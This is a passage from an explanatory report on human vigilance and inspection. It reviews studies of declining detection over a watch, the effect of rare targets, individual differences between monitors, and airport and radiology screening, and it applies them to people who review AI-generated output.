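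Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, suspected that time pressure caused part of this difference, because consulting memory takes longer than comparing two things on a screen. They had 57 students watch pairs of coloured letters for 40 minutes. One group looked for any pair that differed in letter or colour. The other looked for a red "p" with a blue "d", a combination they had to remember. The researchers adjusted how long the letters stayed on screen to suit each student. The declines in the two groups' performance differed only when the analysis counted answers given after a deadline as misses. In a review queue that moves on after a fixed time, some errors that look like failing attention may therefore occur because reviewers are thinking more slowly and run out of time.

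### What 42 studies found

In 1995 Judi See and three colleagues pooled the studies published in English between 1980 and 1992 that had measured sensitivity in adults. There were 42 studies with 138 conditions, a condition being one version of a task. They added another distinction, between sensory signals such as a brighter light and cognitive ones such as a particular digit. Klein and Feltmate reproduce the average fall in sensitivity for each type of task, shown here with the number of conditions in brackets:

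| Type of task | Decline at a low event rate | Decline at a high event rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, sensory signals | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Simultaneous, cognitive signals | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Successive, sensory signals | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Successive, cognitive signals | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

See and her colleagues report an overall average of 0.71. But the table covers only 136 of the 138 conditions, and weighting its figures by the number of conditions gives 0.64, so they must have used more than these figures to calculate the overall average.

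The table counts against the simple version of the taxonomy. Parasuraman and Davies expected the loss in fast successive tasks with sensory signals, which show a decline of 0.72, but fast simultaneous ones show a similar decline of 0.74. Averaged over all conditions, the decline is 0.63 for simultaneous tasks and 0.65 for successive tasks.

See and her colleagues found a three-way interaction, in which the effect of event rate on the decline depends on both the type of comparison and the type of signal. In simultaneous tasks with cognitive signals, the predicted decline grew from about zero at the slowest event rates to 0.5 at the fastest. In successive tasks with sensory signals, it grew from about zero to 1.0. For the other two combinations, the decline was slightly smaller at faster event rates. This interaction is the least secure part of the analysis, because three of the eight averages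 rest on five conditions or fewer, and one rests on a single condition. Reading AI-written text for violations of a remembered policy is probably closest to a successive task with cognitive signals, for which there are eight conditions in all.

See and her colleagues calculated the figure of 0.71 by dividing the fall in sensitivity from the first period of the watch to the last by the square root of the error term for time. In a study that tests the same people repeatedly, that term measures how much the change varies from person to person, excluding stable differences between people. A decline of 0.71 could therefore be large or small compared with those stable differences, depending on how large they are.

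Suppose reviewers' long-run sensitivity has a standard deviation of 0.8, and the scatter left after removing those stable differences has one of 0.3. A fall of 0.213 in d′ during a shift then counts as an effect of 0.71 (0.213 / 0.3). The variance in all the scores would divide up like this:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Stable differences between reviewers | 86% |
| Start or end of the shift | 2% |
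| Everything else | 12% |

If the reviewers were nearly identical, time would explain a far larger share of the variance for the same 0.71. The meta-analysis shows that sensitivity, as these studies measured it, usually falls during a watch, but it doesn't show whether the task or the person explains more of the variance.

In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) mistake partial eta squared, an effect size, for a share of total variance. They cite a review of studies in military, healthcare, nuclear and other jobs in which it often exceeded 0.70, and conclude that "the majority of performance variance is attributable to time-on-task alone". But partial eta squared is the variance due to time divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. In studies that test the same people throughout, that sum excludes stable differences between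 people. If time accounts for 7% of the total variance, error for 3% and stable differences between people for 90%, partial eta squared is 0.70.

### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without a long watch. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published the best-known demonstration of this prevalence effect in 2005. They had volunteers search cluttered pictures of everyday objects for a tool, and varied how many of the pictures contained one. As an illustration, the last column below gives the share of targets that a searcher with a d′ of 3 would miss when using the criterion that minimizes total errors.

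| Pictures with a target | Targets missed | Cheapest miss rate at equal costs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% | 22% |
| 1% | 30% | 51% |

By this standard, the volunteers adjusted less than they should have. When almost every picture is harmless, a faint suspicion is usually wrong, so it makes sense to want more evidence. But missing a weapon does far more harm than searching a bag unnecessarily. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the miss rate that minimizes total harm at 1% prevalence is again 7%.

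In a later series of experiments with simulated X-rays of baggage, Wolfe and his colleagues found that rarity mostly shifted the criterion and left sensitivity about the same: misses rose while false alarms fell. An older experiment fits this account. Klein and Feltmate describe how Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked whether one was slightly larger. Targets appeared on between 2% and 36% of trials. Both hits and false alarms were more frequent when targets were more common, which is what a laxer criterion produces. (Klein and Feltmate describe the shift the other way round, apparently by a slip.)

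Professionals also detect a larger share of threats when threats are common. In 2013 Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 newly trained officers from American airport checkpoints, who searched simulated bags as part of their final evaluation. At most 5% of bags contained a threat in the first three blocks of trials, half did in the fourth, and the last block returned to the low rate. The officers did better in the fourth block than in the first three. They also did better in the last block than in the first three, and were more willing to report a threat. The fourth block gave feedback and the early ones did not, so both the feedback and the higher rate of threats may have contributed to the improvement. The size of the effect may differ for experienced officers at real checkpoints.

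The prevalence of errors is a property of the whole workload, so reviewers can't judge it from a single item. When an AI system makes fewer errors, its reviewers are more likely to miss each one that remains.

### Sensitivity, caution or not looking

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about why detections decline during a watch. That year, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers become stricter about what they report, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor concluded that they become less able to tell signals from non-signals. By the late 1970s most of the evidence favoured a stricter criterion, but the 1995 meta-analysis shifted opinion back towards a loss of sensitivity.

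In 2016 Thomson and colleagues argued that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity was an artefact of having too few false alarms. Suppose a reviewer keeps a d′ of 3 all day, but her criterion rises from 1 in the morning to 1.5 in the afternoon. Her hit rate falls from 69% to 50%. Among 200 sound items, she would expect about one false alarm in the morning and none in the afternoon. d′ cannot be calculated from a false-alarm rate of zero, so analysts often count zero as half a false alarm. Her calculated d′ falls from 3.1 to 2.8, although she can still tell errors from sound items just as well. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, regard this floor effect as a major limitation of current vigilance research.

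Thomson and colleagues also had people watch a stream of words and report any four-legged animal. For one group, some of the other words were animals without four legs, which produced more false alarms. When the researchers compared only these lures with the targets, they found that people's criterion for reporting a target became stricter over time but their sensitivity did not fall. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the literature. Klein and Feltmate agree, and think it is wrong to rule out sensitivity loss in all vigilance tasks, though they accept that some of the measured losses are artefacts.

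Observers may also stop paying attention for a while. Reviewer A from the first section catches 8 of 10 errors and flags 9 of 90 sound items. If A daydreams through a quarter of the items, A will catch about 6 errors and flag about 7 sound items. The calculated d′ then falls from 2.1 to 1.7 and the criterion rises from 0.2 to 0.6, even though A's eyesight, knowledge and standards haven't changed.

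Researchers can separate these causes by varying how strong the signals are. Lapses make people miss even the most obvious signals, while a stricter criterion for reporting a signal makes them miss mainly faint ones. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* used this approach with 99 young adults and found evidence of lapses, stricter criteria and lower sensitivity. But Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that later studies using the same method confirmed only lapses and stricter criteria.

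Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, required an answer to every item so that failures to respond could be identified separately. People judged whether each image in a stream stayed on screen for a short or a long time, and 10% were long. The criterion (c) rose by 0.068 with each block of about five minutes. Sensitivity (d′) fell by 0.022 per block, which was not statistically distinguishable from no change, though the margin of error allows a fall of up to about 0.06. Since the hit rate depends on d′/2 − c, even a fall that large would account for less than a third of the decline in hits. The title fits the results for this task, but the images came one at a time and carried no meaning, unlike most AI output.

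In the best-supported account, people usually become more cautious about reporting signals and lapse more often. They also lose sensitivity in some tasks, though researchers have not yet established which ones. One explanation for the growing caution is that people overestimate at first how common signals are, then adjust as they learn the real rate. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, describes a more harmful version, the "vicious circle" hypothesis, in which an observer who becomes more cautious reports fewer signals, concludes from this that signals are rarer than they are, and becomes more cautious still.

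An employer needs to know which of these is happening before choosing a remedy. If reviewers have started to need too much evidence before they flag an error, the employer can tell them how much harm a miss does or correct their idea of how common errors are. If they have become worse at telling errors from correct work, a clearer display or a slower pace would suit them better. If their attention lapses, they need shorter sessions or breaks. Any of these remedies might have suited the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who let more dangerous commands through as a session went on.

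### Does the job create the problem?

In *In Search of Vigilance*, Hancock (2013) argues that detection rates fall because people are responding to monitoring that someone else has forced on them. He thinks psychologists are wrong to treat the fall as a shrinking capacity to attend, and calls it an increment in being "invigilant" instead. His subtitle uses the medical term "iatrogenic", which describes harm caused by treatment, and he suggests that modern technical environments may create new psychological phenomena of this sort.

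Much of the evidence above is consistent with his view. Mackworth modelled his experiment on the radar operator's job, and later laboratory studies used the same kind of task, a long unbroken watch for faint, rare signals that the observer can't influence. When those features change, the decline in performance often shrinks or disappears. In a Canadian study that See describes, air-defence operators identified aircraft on live displays to which researchers had added simulated ones. Their performance didn't decline overall during a watch, although it did on the midnight shift.

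People who do monitoring tasks report a heavy mental workload (Grier, 2003), and their ratings are generally higher than those for mental arithmetic (National Academies Press). Earlier researchers thought instead that detection fell because these tasks demanded too little.

Sharpe and colleagues argue instead that attention may have biological limits that no design removes. Lifeguards' performance has declined as early as five minutes into continuous surveillance, and experience reduced the decline without eliminating it. In a sample of ten thousand people, even those at the best age for sustained attention got worse over time. Caffeine and the drug modafinil reduce the decline but don't prevent it entirely. Klein and Feltmate report a similar decline in rats and jumping spiders, which suggests that the problem isn't purely modern, although dolphins kept detecting tones for at least 120 hours.

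Nearly all the evidence for a limit comes from the enforced monitoring that Hancock blames, so it doesn't settle whether people get worse because of a limit they all share or because of a fault in the job. Sharpe and colleagues themselves say it is an open question whether a hard limit exists.

The two sides are closer on what to do. Sharpe and colleagues call passive monitoring of automated systems "perhaps the worst possible fit for human attentional architecture", and they extend this to checking AI output. They want designers to give people less of this work, through rotation or by dividing tasks differently between people and machines. Hancock also places the fault in the assignment. The two sides differ on whether a better-designed watch could hold people's attention indefinitely or every watch needs a time limit.

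A limit that everyone shares would increase misses without increasing the differences between reviewers. People do differ in how well they keep watch, and an employer who wants to select for this needs a way to predict who will do it well.

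## How well do ability and personality predict who will miss things?

For decades, psychologists hoped to identify good monitors with a personality questionnaire, and extraversion looked like a promising trait. Hans Eysenck proposed in 1967 that introverts have a higher resting level of arousal than extraverts. If so, introverts should stay alert longer in monotonous work and miss fewer signals.

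In *Extraversion and vigilance performance: 30 years of inconsistencies*, Koelega (1992) pooled 53 studies of whether introverts monitor better than extraverts. Later researchers disagree about what the review found. According to Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, it found that introverts consistently detect more signals and decline less over time. Smulders and Meijer (2008), in *Extraversion and performance*, describe mild support for Eysenck's theory and many null results, which fits the review's subtitle better. Hughes (1990), in *A meta-analysis of introvert/extravert differences in vigilance performance*, had also found that introversion predicts monitoring performance, but the effect depended on how researchers measured it.

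A weak effect would produce this sort of record even if it were the same in every study. If introversion had a true correlation of 0.15 with the share of signals detected, a study of 40 people would find a statistically significant result only about 15% of the time.

Smulders and Meijer compared extremes to make any difference easier to see. From about 370 students, they picked 22 strong introverts and 21 strong extraverts, who spent 27 minutes pressing a button to show which way an arrow pointed. The groups did not differ reliably in average speed or accuracy. But when the arrows were hard to make out, the extraverts' slowest responses became much slower as the task went on. Smulders and Meijer argue that the slowest responses may matter more than the average in real monitoring. That is plausible, though 43 people is a small sample for such a specific pattern.

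### Ability, engagement and coping

In *Individual differences in vigilance*, Shaw, Matthews and colleagues (2010) tested 210 people on personality, cognitive ability, stress and coping (how people deal with stress), then gave each person one of two demanding visual vigilance tasks. Personality traits predicted detections only weakly, although extraverts again did somewhat worse. Ability, coping and task engagement were more strongly linked to performance.

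Personality did predict how people felt during the watch, which helps explain why personality predicts detections so poorly. If a trait correlates at 0.3 with engagement, and engagement correlates at 0.2 with detections, the trait's effect through engagement is a correlation of only 0.06.

Task engagement is the energy, motivation and concentration that people report at the time. Matthews, Warm and Smith (2017), in *Task Engagement and Attentional Resources*, measured it before and after people did vigilance tasks of 12 minutes each. In one study, 220 students looked for lines that were longer than usual, either by comparing two lines on the screen or by comparing both with a length they had to remember. In the other, about 200 people looked for the letter O among similar shapes on two days several months apart. Engagement had these correlations with the share of targets detected:

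| Task | Engagement before | Engagement after |
|---|---|---|
| Lines, compared on the screen | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Lines, compared with memory | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Letters, first day | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Letters, second day | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Engagement therefore explains between 4% and 10% of the variance in detections. Ratings taken before the task are more useful, because people who have just done badly may report low engagement as a result.

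Engagement is also temporary. On the second day of the letter study, 96 people had a cold. They reported much lower engagement and detected fewer targets, and in the statistical model the drop in engagement accounted for the whole effect of the cold on detection. An employer could ask reviewers how alert they feel before a shift, but a low rating on one day is little help in deciding whom to hire.

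Combining several measures works better. According to Matthews, Warm and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting battlefield vigilance*, standard psychological tests typically predict less than 10% of the variance in vigilance performance. They gave 462 people a set of ability tests, questionnaires about stress and a short, demanding vigilance task. Each person then monitored one of four versions of a simulated battlefield display for an hour. The combined measures predicted 24% to 44% of the variance, depending on the version. This corresponds to correlations of 0.49 to 0.66, compared with about 0.3 at best for standard tests.

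Some of that improvement may have come from the short vigilance task, which resembled the job. The link between ability and detection also depended on how much the battlefield task relied on working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a few seconds. An ability test that helps pick reviewers for one kind of monitoring task may therefore be less useful for another.

*Predicting Performance, Subjective States And Coping Strategy In A Vigilance Task* (Teo, Szalma and Schmidt, 2011) found more evidence of this person-by-task interaction. The study varied the type of signal and whether people monitored one, two or four displays. Whether cognitive traits predicted performance, workload and stress depended mostly on the type of signal. For emotional traits, it also depended on the number of displays. Some of the inconsistency in thirty years of research may be due to researchers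 using different tasks.

Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues, in *Selection For Vigilance Assignments* (2011), reviewed attempts to select people by eyesight and hearing, aptitude, sex, age and personality, and judged them "ineffective". They proposed giving candidates a short set of demanding tasks and measuring how they respond. Matthews, Warm and colleagues had tested this approach in *Task Engagement, Cerebral Blood Flow Velocity, and Diagnostic Monitoring for Sustained Attention* (2010), measuring people's engagement, coping and speed of blood flow in the brain during a set of short tasks. These measures predicted how well 187 people later did in a 36-minute watch for sensory signals and how well another 107 did in a watch for cognitive ones. Few employers will want to measure applicants' blood flow with ultrasound, but they could much more easily give applicants a short, demanding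 task and count their errors.

### A sample of the task

Peltier and Becker tested how much such a sample can predict. They had 141 students search displays of 24 shapes for a letter T. The other shapes were slightly distorted Ls. A T appeared in 27 of 270 displays in the version with rare targets and in 27 of 54 in the version with frequent targets. The students also took tests of memory, attention and vigilance and filled in a 20-item personality questionnaire.

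The table shows how well each measure predicted accuracy with rare targets. Peltier and Becker calculated accuracy as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Beta is the predicted change in accuracy, in standard deviations, when one measure rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

| Measure | What the students did | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Search with frequent targets | Looked for the same T in 54 displays | 0.60 |
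| Extraversion | Answered questions about themselves | −0.15 |
| Visual memory | Remembered the colours of four to eight squares | 0.14 |
| Attentional control | Responded to targets after helpful or misleading arrows | 0.14 |
| Vigilance | Watched letters for 15 minutes for an X after an A | 0.13 |

Together these measures explained 52% of the variance between students in how well they searched for rare targets. Performance in searching for frequent targets had a correlation of 0.67 with this outcome, so it would have explained about 45% by itself. The other four measures added about 7 percentage points. In a separate step, adding all five broad personality traits to the cognitive measures raised the variance explained by 2 percentage points.

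The 52% is a share of the differences between people on one task and doesn't include the effect of the task. The same students found 58% of the targets when targets were frequent and 40% when they were rare. A test can therefore predict very well who will miss more of the rare targets, even if everyone misses too many.

Still, a sample of the task predicted performance far better than a general trait did, and it took only about ten minutes including practice. Peltier and Becker note that only about 0.3% of breast-screening images show cancer. An employer would need about 10,000 images at that rate to see how someone handles 30 cancers. A task sample with targets in half the images would need only 60.

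The study probably overstates somewhat how well the sample would predict performance in hiring. Students did the two searches back to back, so anyone who was tired or unmotivated that day would do badly on both. The two searches also used identical shapes, but a test for someone who will review AI-written code can't match the job so closely, because the errors will vary.

The vigilance measure, however, was unlikely to predict anything. Peltier and Becker subtracted each student's score in the first quarter of the letter task from the score in the last quarter. Each quarter had only about ten targets, so one extra miss changed the result by about 10 percentage points, roughly the standard deviation between students. On average, scores did not decline. The low beta is therefore weak evidence about whether the ability to sustain attention matters.

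Unreliable measurement doesn't explain why visual memory predicts rare-target accuracy only weakly. Clark, Birch-Hurst and colleagues (2022), in *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science*, gave 160 students a similar memory test twice, one to three weeks apart, and found a reliability of 0.77, which means that 77% of the variance in scores reflected lasting differences between people. Correcting for this amount of error would raise memory's correlation with accuracy only from 0.29 to about 0.33.

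Research by Matthews, Warm and Smith supports the same conclusion. Students' hit rates on the two line tasks correlated at 0.59, nearly three times as strongly as either correlated with engagement. But a model with a separate ability for each task fitted the data better than one with a single general ability. Even switching from comparing lines on the screen to comparing them from memory somewhat changed which students did well.

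Some of Peltier and Becker's students found more rare targets than others, seemingly because they kept looking for longer. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 with the time students took before deciding that a display had no target. The more accurate students weren't just readier to report a target, since false alarms were rare throughout. Making everyone slow down may not help, because forcing people to respond more slowly in an earlier experiment didn't improve their detection of rare targets. The extra time may partly be a sign of careful search rather than its cause.

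Conscientiousness had almost no correlation with accuracy in this study (−0.04). Wagner, Zurlo and Rusconi (2024), in *Individual differences in visual search*, reviewed the wider literature and found consistent links between search performance and both conscientiousness and the ability to process visual information. In one study they describe, the more conscientious people in a group of trained searchers missed fewer targets. Conscientiousness may matter more among people who search for a living than among students earning course credit. Even a consistent link can be too weak to help much in choosing between two applicants.

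### How much people differ

People differ considerably in how often they miss things, even though personality predicts those differences only weakly. In Peltier and Becker's search for rare targets, students' hit rates had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, slightly more than the 18-point gap between the average hit rates for rare and frequent targets.

Part of this spread is due to chance, which alone would give a standard deviation of about 9 points on a test with only 27 targets. Removing that variance leaves a standard deviation of √(21² − 9²), or about 19 points. Most of the difference between students therefore isn't due to chance, although some may reflect how they felt that day.

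Luck affects people's scores more when there are fewer targets. Peltier and Becker describe an earlier study of rare-target search in which 3 of 40 people found no targets and 8 found all of them. Scores this extreme are much more likely to occur by chance with five targets than with fifty.

*Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* (Martínez-Pérez, Andreu and colleagues, 2023) tested 78 students on a task in which responding automatically can lead to errors. The students saw 900 digits in about 18 minutes and had to press a button for every digit except 3 and 7 in the easier version, or every digit except 3 in the harder version. Rarer exceptions make the task harder because people get more used to pressing.

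Students held back correctly 65% of the time in the easier version of the task and 55% in the harder one. Within each version, students' scores in a quarter of the session had a standard deviation of 20 to 26 points. Each quarter of the harder version had about 25 digits that called for holding back, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 10 points. Removing that chance variation lowers a standard deviation of 25 points to about 23, which is still more than twice the 10-point difference between the two versions. Working-memory capacity had no significant effect on performance.

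Attention may not explain all of these differences. Welhaf and Kane (2023) point out in *A Nomothetic Span Approach to the Construct Validation of Sustained Attention Consistency* that scores on this kind of task also depend on how people trade speed against accuracy. Someone who decides to respond quickly will make more errors, and a clear instruction about the consequences of errors might change that.

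*An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* (McGarry, Neilson and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite pattern. Thirty-two people watched a pressure gauge for small needle movements, at either 15 or 50 readings a minute. The researchers measured sensitivity with an index called A, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

In both experiments different people did each version, so the published test statistics show how much of the variance in people's overall scores the version explains:

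| Experiment | Average score, easier version | Average score, harder version | Variance explained by version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez-Pérez and colleagues, digits | 65% | 55% | 6% |
| McGarry and colleagues, gauge | 0.92 | 0.85 | 44% |

The rough 95% intervals are 0 to 19% for the digits and 17% to 67% for the gauge. The rest of the variance includes lasting differences between people, interaction, and noise.

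Much of the difference between the two results probably comes from how much each study changed the task. McGarry and colleagues more than tripled the pace and made the timing irregular, while Martínez-Pérez and colleagues only raised the share of digits that needed a press from 78% to 89%. Neither result is a general estimate of how much the task matters.

### Who gets worse during a watch?

Average performance usually declines during a watch, but McGarry and colleagues found that a third to two thirds of their participants improved from the first ten-minute block to the third. They take this as evidence that the average trend may not represent most people.

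Noise could explain much of it. Sensitivity fell by 0.024 on average, and the changes had a standard deviation of 0.043. If everyone's true sensitivity fell by exactly 0.024 and all the variation came from noise, about 29% of people would still appear to improve. Noise on this scale is plausible because the slower version had only 15 targets per block, so catching one more target raised the hit rate by nearly 7 percentage points. Noise alone doesn't easily explain two thirds of people improving, but McGarry and colleagues describe that count as informal and made after the fact.

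A change in a person's score is harder to measure than the score itself, because subtracting one score from another removes what is stable about the person but keeps the measurement error in both scores. Suppose a hospital plants 25 errors in each half of a shift. Reviewers catch 60% on average, and their true hit rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. Hit rates fall by an average of 10 points from the first half to the second, and the true falls have a standard deviation of 5 points. Chance adds a standard deviation of about 10 points to each reviewer's measured hit rate in each half.

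| Measure | True variance | Variance due to chance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall level (50 errors) | 225 | 48 | 0.82 |
| Change between halves (25 errors each) | 25 | 192 | 0.12 |

The hospital would learn fairly well which reviewers catch more errors overall, but almost nothing about which ones get worse from the first half to the second. Only about 2% of reviewers in this example actually improve, but about 20% would appear to. To measure this change as reliably as the overall catch rate, the hospital would need well over 700 seeded errors in each half.

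The published evidence shows a similar gap. In *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, a study with a large sample, most slopes of decline had problematic reliability, and overall scores on the same test appear to be more reliable than difference scores. *The applicability of a cueing paradigm to study individual differences* reports a comparable problem in measuring how attention weakens across space rather than over time. Over two weeks, people's overall scores correlated above 0.6, but their slopes correlated at only 0.27.

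People's overall levels of vigilance seem to persist. When Matthews, Warm and Smith retested people after several months, models that left out a link between detection on the two days fitted very poorly.

Clark and colleagues give another reason why some well-known effects are poor measures of individuals. Experimenters prefer tasks in which almost everyone shows the effect to a similar degree, because small samples then give clear results. But when people hardly differ, even a little noise can change their ranking. The decline in performance during a watch can therefore be one of the most dependable findings about people in general and still be a poor basis for ranking them.

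Reaction times show individual decline more clearly because every response provides a measurement. In *Dopaminergic Polymorphisms Associated with Time-on-Task Declines and Fatigue*, 332 young adults responded as fast as they could to a simple signal for 20 minutes. They were 14.2% slower on average in the last four minutes than in the first four. One person became 12.9% faster and another 101.4% slower. The average decline was 1.3 times the standard deviation between people, which implies that about one person in ten improved. People appear to differ greatly in how much they slow down, but few get faster. However, the test measured speed, and participants rarely missed a signal, so it doesn't show who would miss more errors late in a shift.

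Poor reliability also shrinks any observed correlation between traits and decline. If a trait had a true correlation of 0.5 with how much the hospital's reviewers decline, the observed correlation would be only about 0.17. Null results for personality and the vigilance decrement are therefore weak evidence that no link exists. The weak correlations with overall detection are more convincing, because researchers can measure overall detection much more reliably.

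Combining several tests can reduce the error. Welhaf and Kane reanalysed two studies that used several tasks to measure how much people's reaction times varied and how often their minds wandered. The variation shared by these measures was related to working memory, motivation and alertness. A general ability to sustain attention may therefore exist, even though any single test measures it poorly. An employer selecting for it would need several tests, and they would still have to predict errors on the job better than a sample of the work does.

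## How do people and cases compare in professional inspection work?

Most of the vigilance and search experiments tested students on artificial displays they had first seen that day. Professional inspectors have had training, and employers have usually selected them in some way, so they might differ less from one another than students do. The cases they inspect probably vary more, since suitcases and lungs come in more forms than a letter T among distorted Ls.

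Researchers can separate the effects of inspectors and cases by having every inspector check the same items, or by randomly assigning a large number of items so that everyone gets about the same mix.

### Airport X-ray screening

In *How Image Based Factors and Human Factors Contribute to Threat Detection Performance*, Bolfing, Halbherr and Schwaninger (2008) gave 90 professional screeners from two European airports the same 2,048 X-ray images of bags. Half the images contained a gun, a knife, a home-made bomb or another dangerous object, and the other half showed the same bags without it. The screeners marked each bag as OK or not OK, and d′ measured how well they told dangerous bags from harmless ones.

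The researchers varied the images so that each of 64 objects appeared face-on or turned by 85 degrees, with little or much overlap from other items, and in a bag that was simple or complex and small or large. A bag counted as complex if it had large areas that X-rays barely penetrated and a lot of fine detail.

Measured properties of the images explained 68% of the variance between images, while hours of computer-based training, together with age, explained 69% of the variance between screeners. These similar percentages don't show that task and person matter equally, because they are shares of two different variances. The first is based on each image's average over all the screeners, and the second on each screener's average over all the images.

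If the variance between images is 400 units and the variance between screeners is 100, the image properties explain 272 units, while training and age explain 69. If the variances are swapped, the image properties explain 68 units, while training and age explain 276. Both results fit the published percentages. Every screener saw every image, so the data could show which variance is larger, but Bolfing and colleagues don't report the comparison.

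The strongest image predictor was a measure of the screeners' own performance. The researchers scored how hard an object was to recognise from a given angle by using the screeners' results on the seven other images that showed the same object from that angle. A high score means that a particular gun seen from the side, for example, is hard to spot in any bag. The score doesn't show why, and nobody could calculate it for a new object without testing people first.

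The size of the bag hardly mattered, which surprised the researchers because people usually do worse when they have more to search. Clutter by itself was also a poor predictor, with correlations between −0.02 and −0.09. Which way the dangerous object faced and what lay on top of it seem to have mattered more than how much the bag held.

Bolfing and colleagues also report effect sizes (η²) of 0.51 for overlap, 0.40 for bag complexity, 0.34 for viewing angle and 0.33 for object type. These add up to 1.58, so they can't be shares of one total. They are presumably partial eta squared values, which leave out stable differences between screeners, so they don't show that images matter more than screeners either.

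The results differed by type of object:

| Object | Variance between images explained by image properties | Variance between screeners explained by training and age |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 60% | 61% |
| Knives | 70% | 59% |
| Home-made bombs | 38% | 73% |
| Other | 77% | 65% |

People already know what a knife looks like, so the main difficulty is seeing it. A home-made bomb consists of explosive, a fuse, cables and a power source, and a screener has to know how these look on an X-ray. Bolfing and colleagues conclude that finding bombs depends more on knowledge. But the 38% may also be low because each part of a bomb has its own angle and overlap, and a single score for the whole object measures these poorly. Bomb images may therefore vary in difficulty as much as the others do, in ways the researchers didn't measure.

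Training was more closely linked to detection when objects were rotated than when they faced the screener, but the link varied much less with overlap between objects. Practice therefore seems to remove some of the difficulty of an awkward angle, but a knife under a laptop remains hard to see. However, the researchers didn't assign the training hours, so screeners who trained more may also have been more motivated. They also knew the test format well because the test ran inside the same training program.

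Bolfing and colleagues recommend both redesigning the task and improving the selection and training of screeners. For the task, they suggest scanners that show each bag from several angles and an alarm for bags too dense to see through.

### Reading medical scans

In *Can clinicians identify community-acquired pneumonia on ultralow-dose CT?*, ten non-radiologist clinicians took a training course and then read the same 128 scans. Measured against a radiologist's assessment, their hit rates ranged from 62% to 94% and their false-alarm rates from 11% to 70%. The published averages suggest that roughly 70 of the scans showed pneumonia. If all ten clinicians had been equally good and equally cautious, their hit rates would typically have spread over about 14 percentage points by chance, compared with the actual 32, and their false-alarm rates over about 19, compared with the actual 59.

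Experience didn't explain these differences. The five junior clinicians did slightly better than the five consultants, although a comparison of so few people could easily miss a real advantage for either group.

In the same study, the clinicians' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. For yes-or-no answers, that figure is approximately the share of the variance in answers that comes from differences between scans. Differences in how readily the clinicians said yes explain less than a tenth, by a rough calculation from the published ranges. The rest, around 40%, comes from interaction between clinicians and scans and from noise.

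Most of the 54% probably reflects which patients had pneumonia, not how hard their scans were to read. Good readers would give different answers for different scans even if every scan were equally easy. Finding that cases explain more of the variance in answers than readers do is therefore almost trivial, and the comparison is interesting only for errors.

*Incidental Malignancies in the Emergency Department* had ten physicians look for nine cancers that an emergency department had missed, and each found between two and four. The physicians did not differ significantly, and the study attributes the misses to the cases rather than to individual expertise. It also cites the very weak agreement between physicians as evidence, but if the cases had decided the results, the physicians would have found and missed the same cancers, and so agreed strongly.

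The narrow range of scores is better evidence. If ten equally good readers had the same chance of spotting every cancer, their highest and lowest scores would usually differ by about four, but here they differed by only two. Some of the cancers were probably visible to nearly everyone and others to almost nobody. Still, nine cases are too few to rule out moderate differences between physicians, and the study left out the cancers the department had caught, which were presumably easier.

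Qualifications matter more when they vary widely. In *Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies*, radiologists and radiology trainees reported fluid around the lungs significantly more often than trainees from other fields. The radiology group may have been better at seeing the fluid or may have needed less evidence to report it.

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, tried to separate these two explanations in hospital work. They used 5.5 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. Each X-ray went to whichever radiologist was available, so allocation was close to random once the researchers adjusted for time and place. They counted a miss when a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis but received one within ten days.

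To illustrate their reasoning, suppose two radiologists each see 1,000 similar patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia. Radiologist A diagnoses pneumonia in 100 patients, 90 of them correctly, and so misses 10 cases. Radiologist B diagnoses it in 120 patients, 85 of them correctly, and misses 15. If B were as skilled as A and only more willing to diagnose pneumonia, B would miss fewer cases than A. B misses more, so B must be less skilled.

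The radiologists in the data followed this pattern. Those who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss it more often, which differences in caution alone can't explain. These were the differences between radiologists at the 10th and 90th percentiles of each measure:

| Measure | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Patients diagnosed with pneumonia | 8.9% | 12.3% |
| Patients sent home with undiagnosed pneumonia | 0.2% | 1.8% |

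Radiologists' pneumonia diagnosis rates have a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. About one patient in ten receives the diagnosis, so the yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of about 31 points from patient to patient. The choice of radiologist therefore explains only about 0.2% of the variance in who gets the diagnosis. Yet patients of a radiologist at the 90th percentile for misses are nine times as likely to go home with undiagnosed pneumonia as patients of one at the 10th. A hospital that looked only at the share of variance would badly underestimate how much the radiologist matters.

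Chan and colleagues then fitted a model in which each radiologist has a level of skill and a view of how bad a miss is. On average, radiologists acted as if a miss were 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. The correlation between a radiologist's impression and the patient's true condition ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. Skill explained 39% of the variation in decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes.

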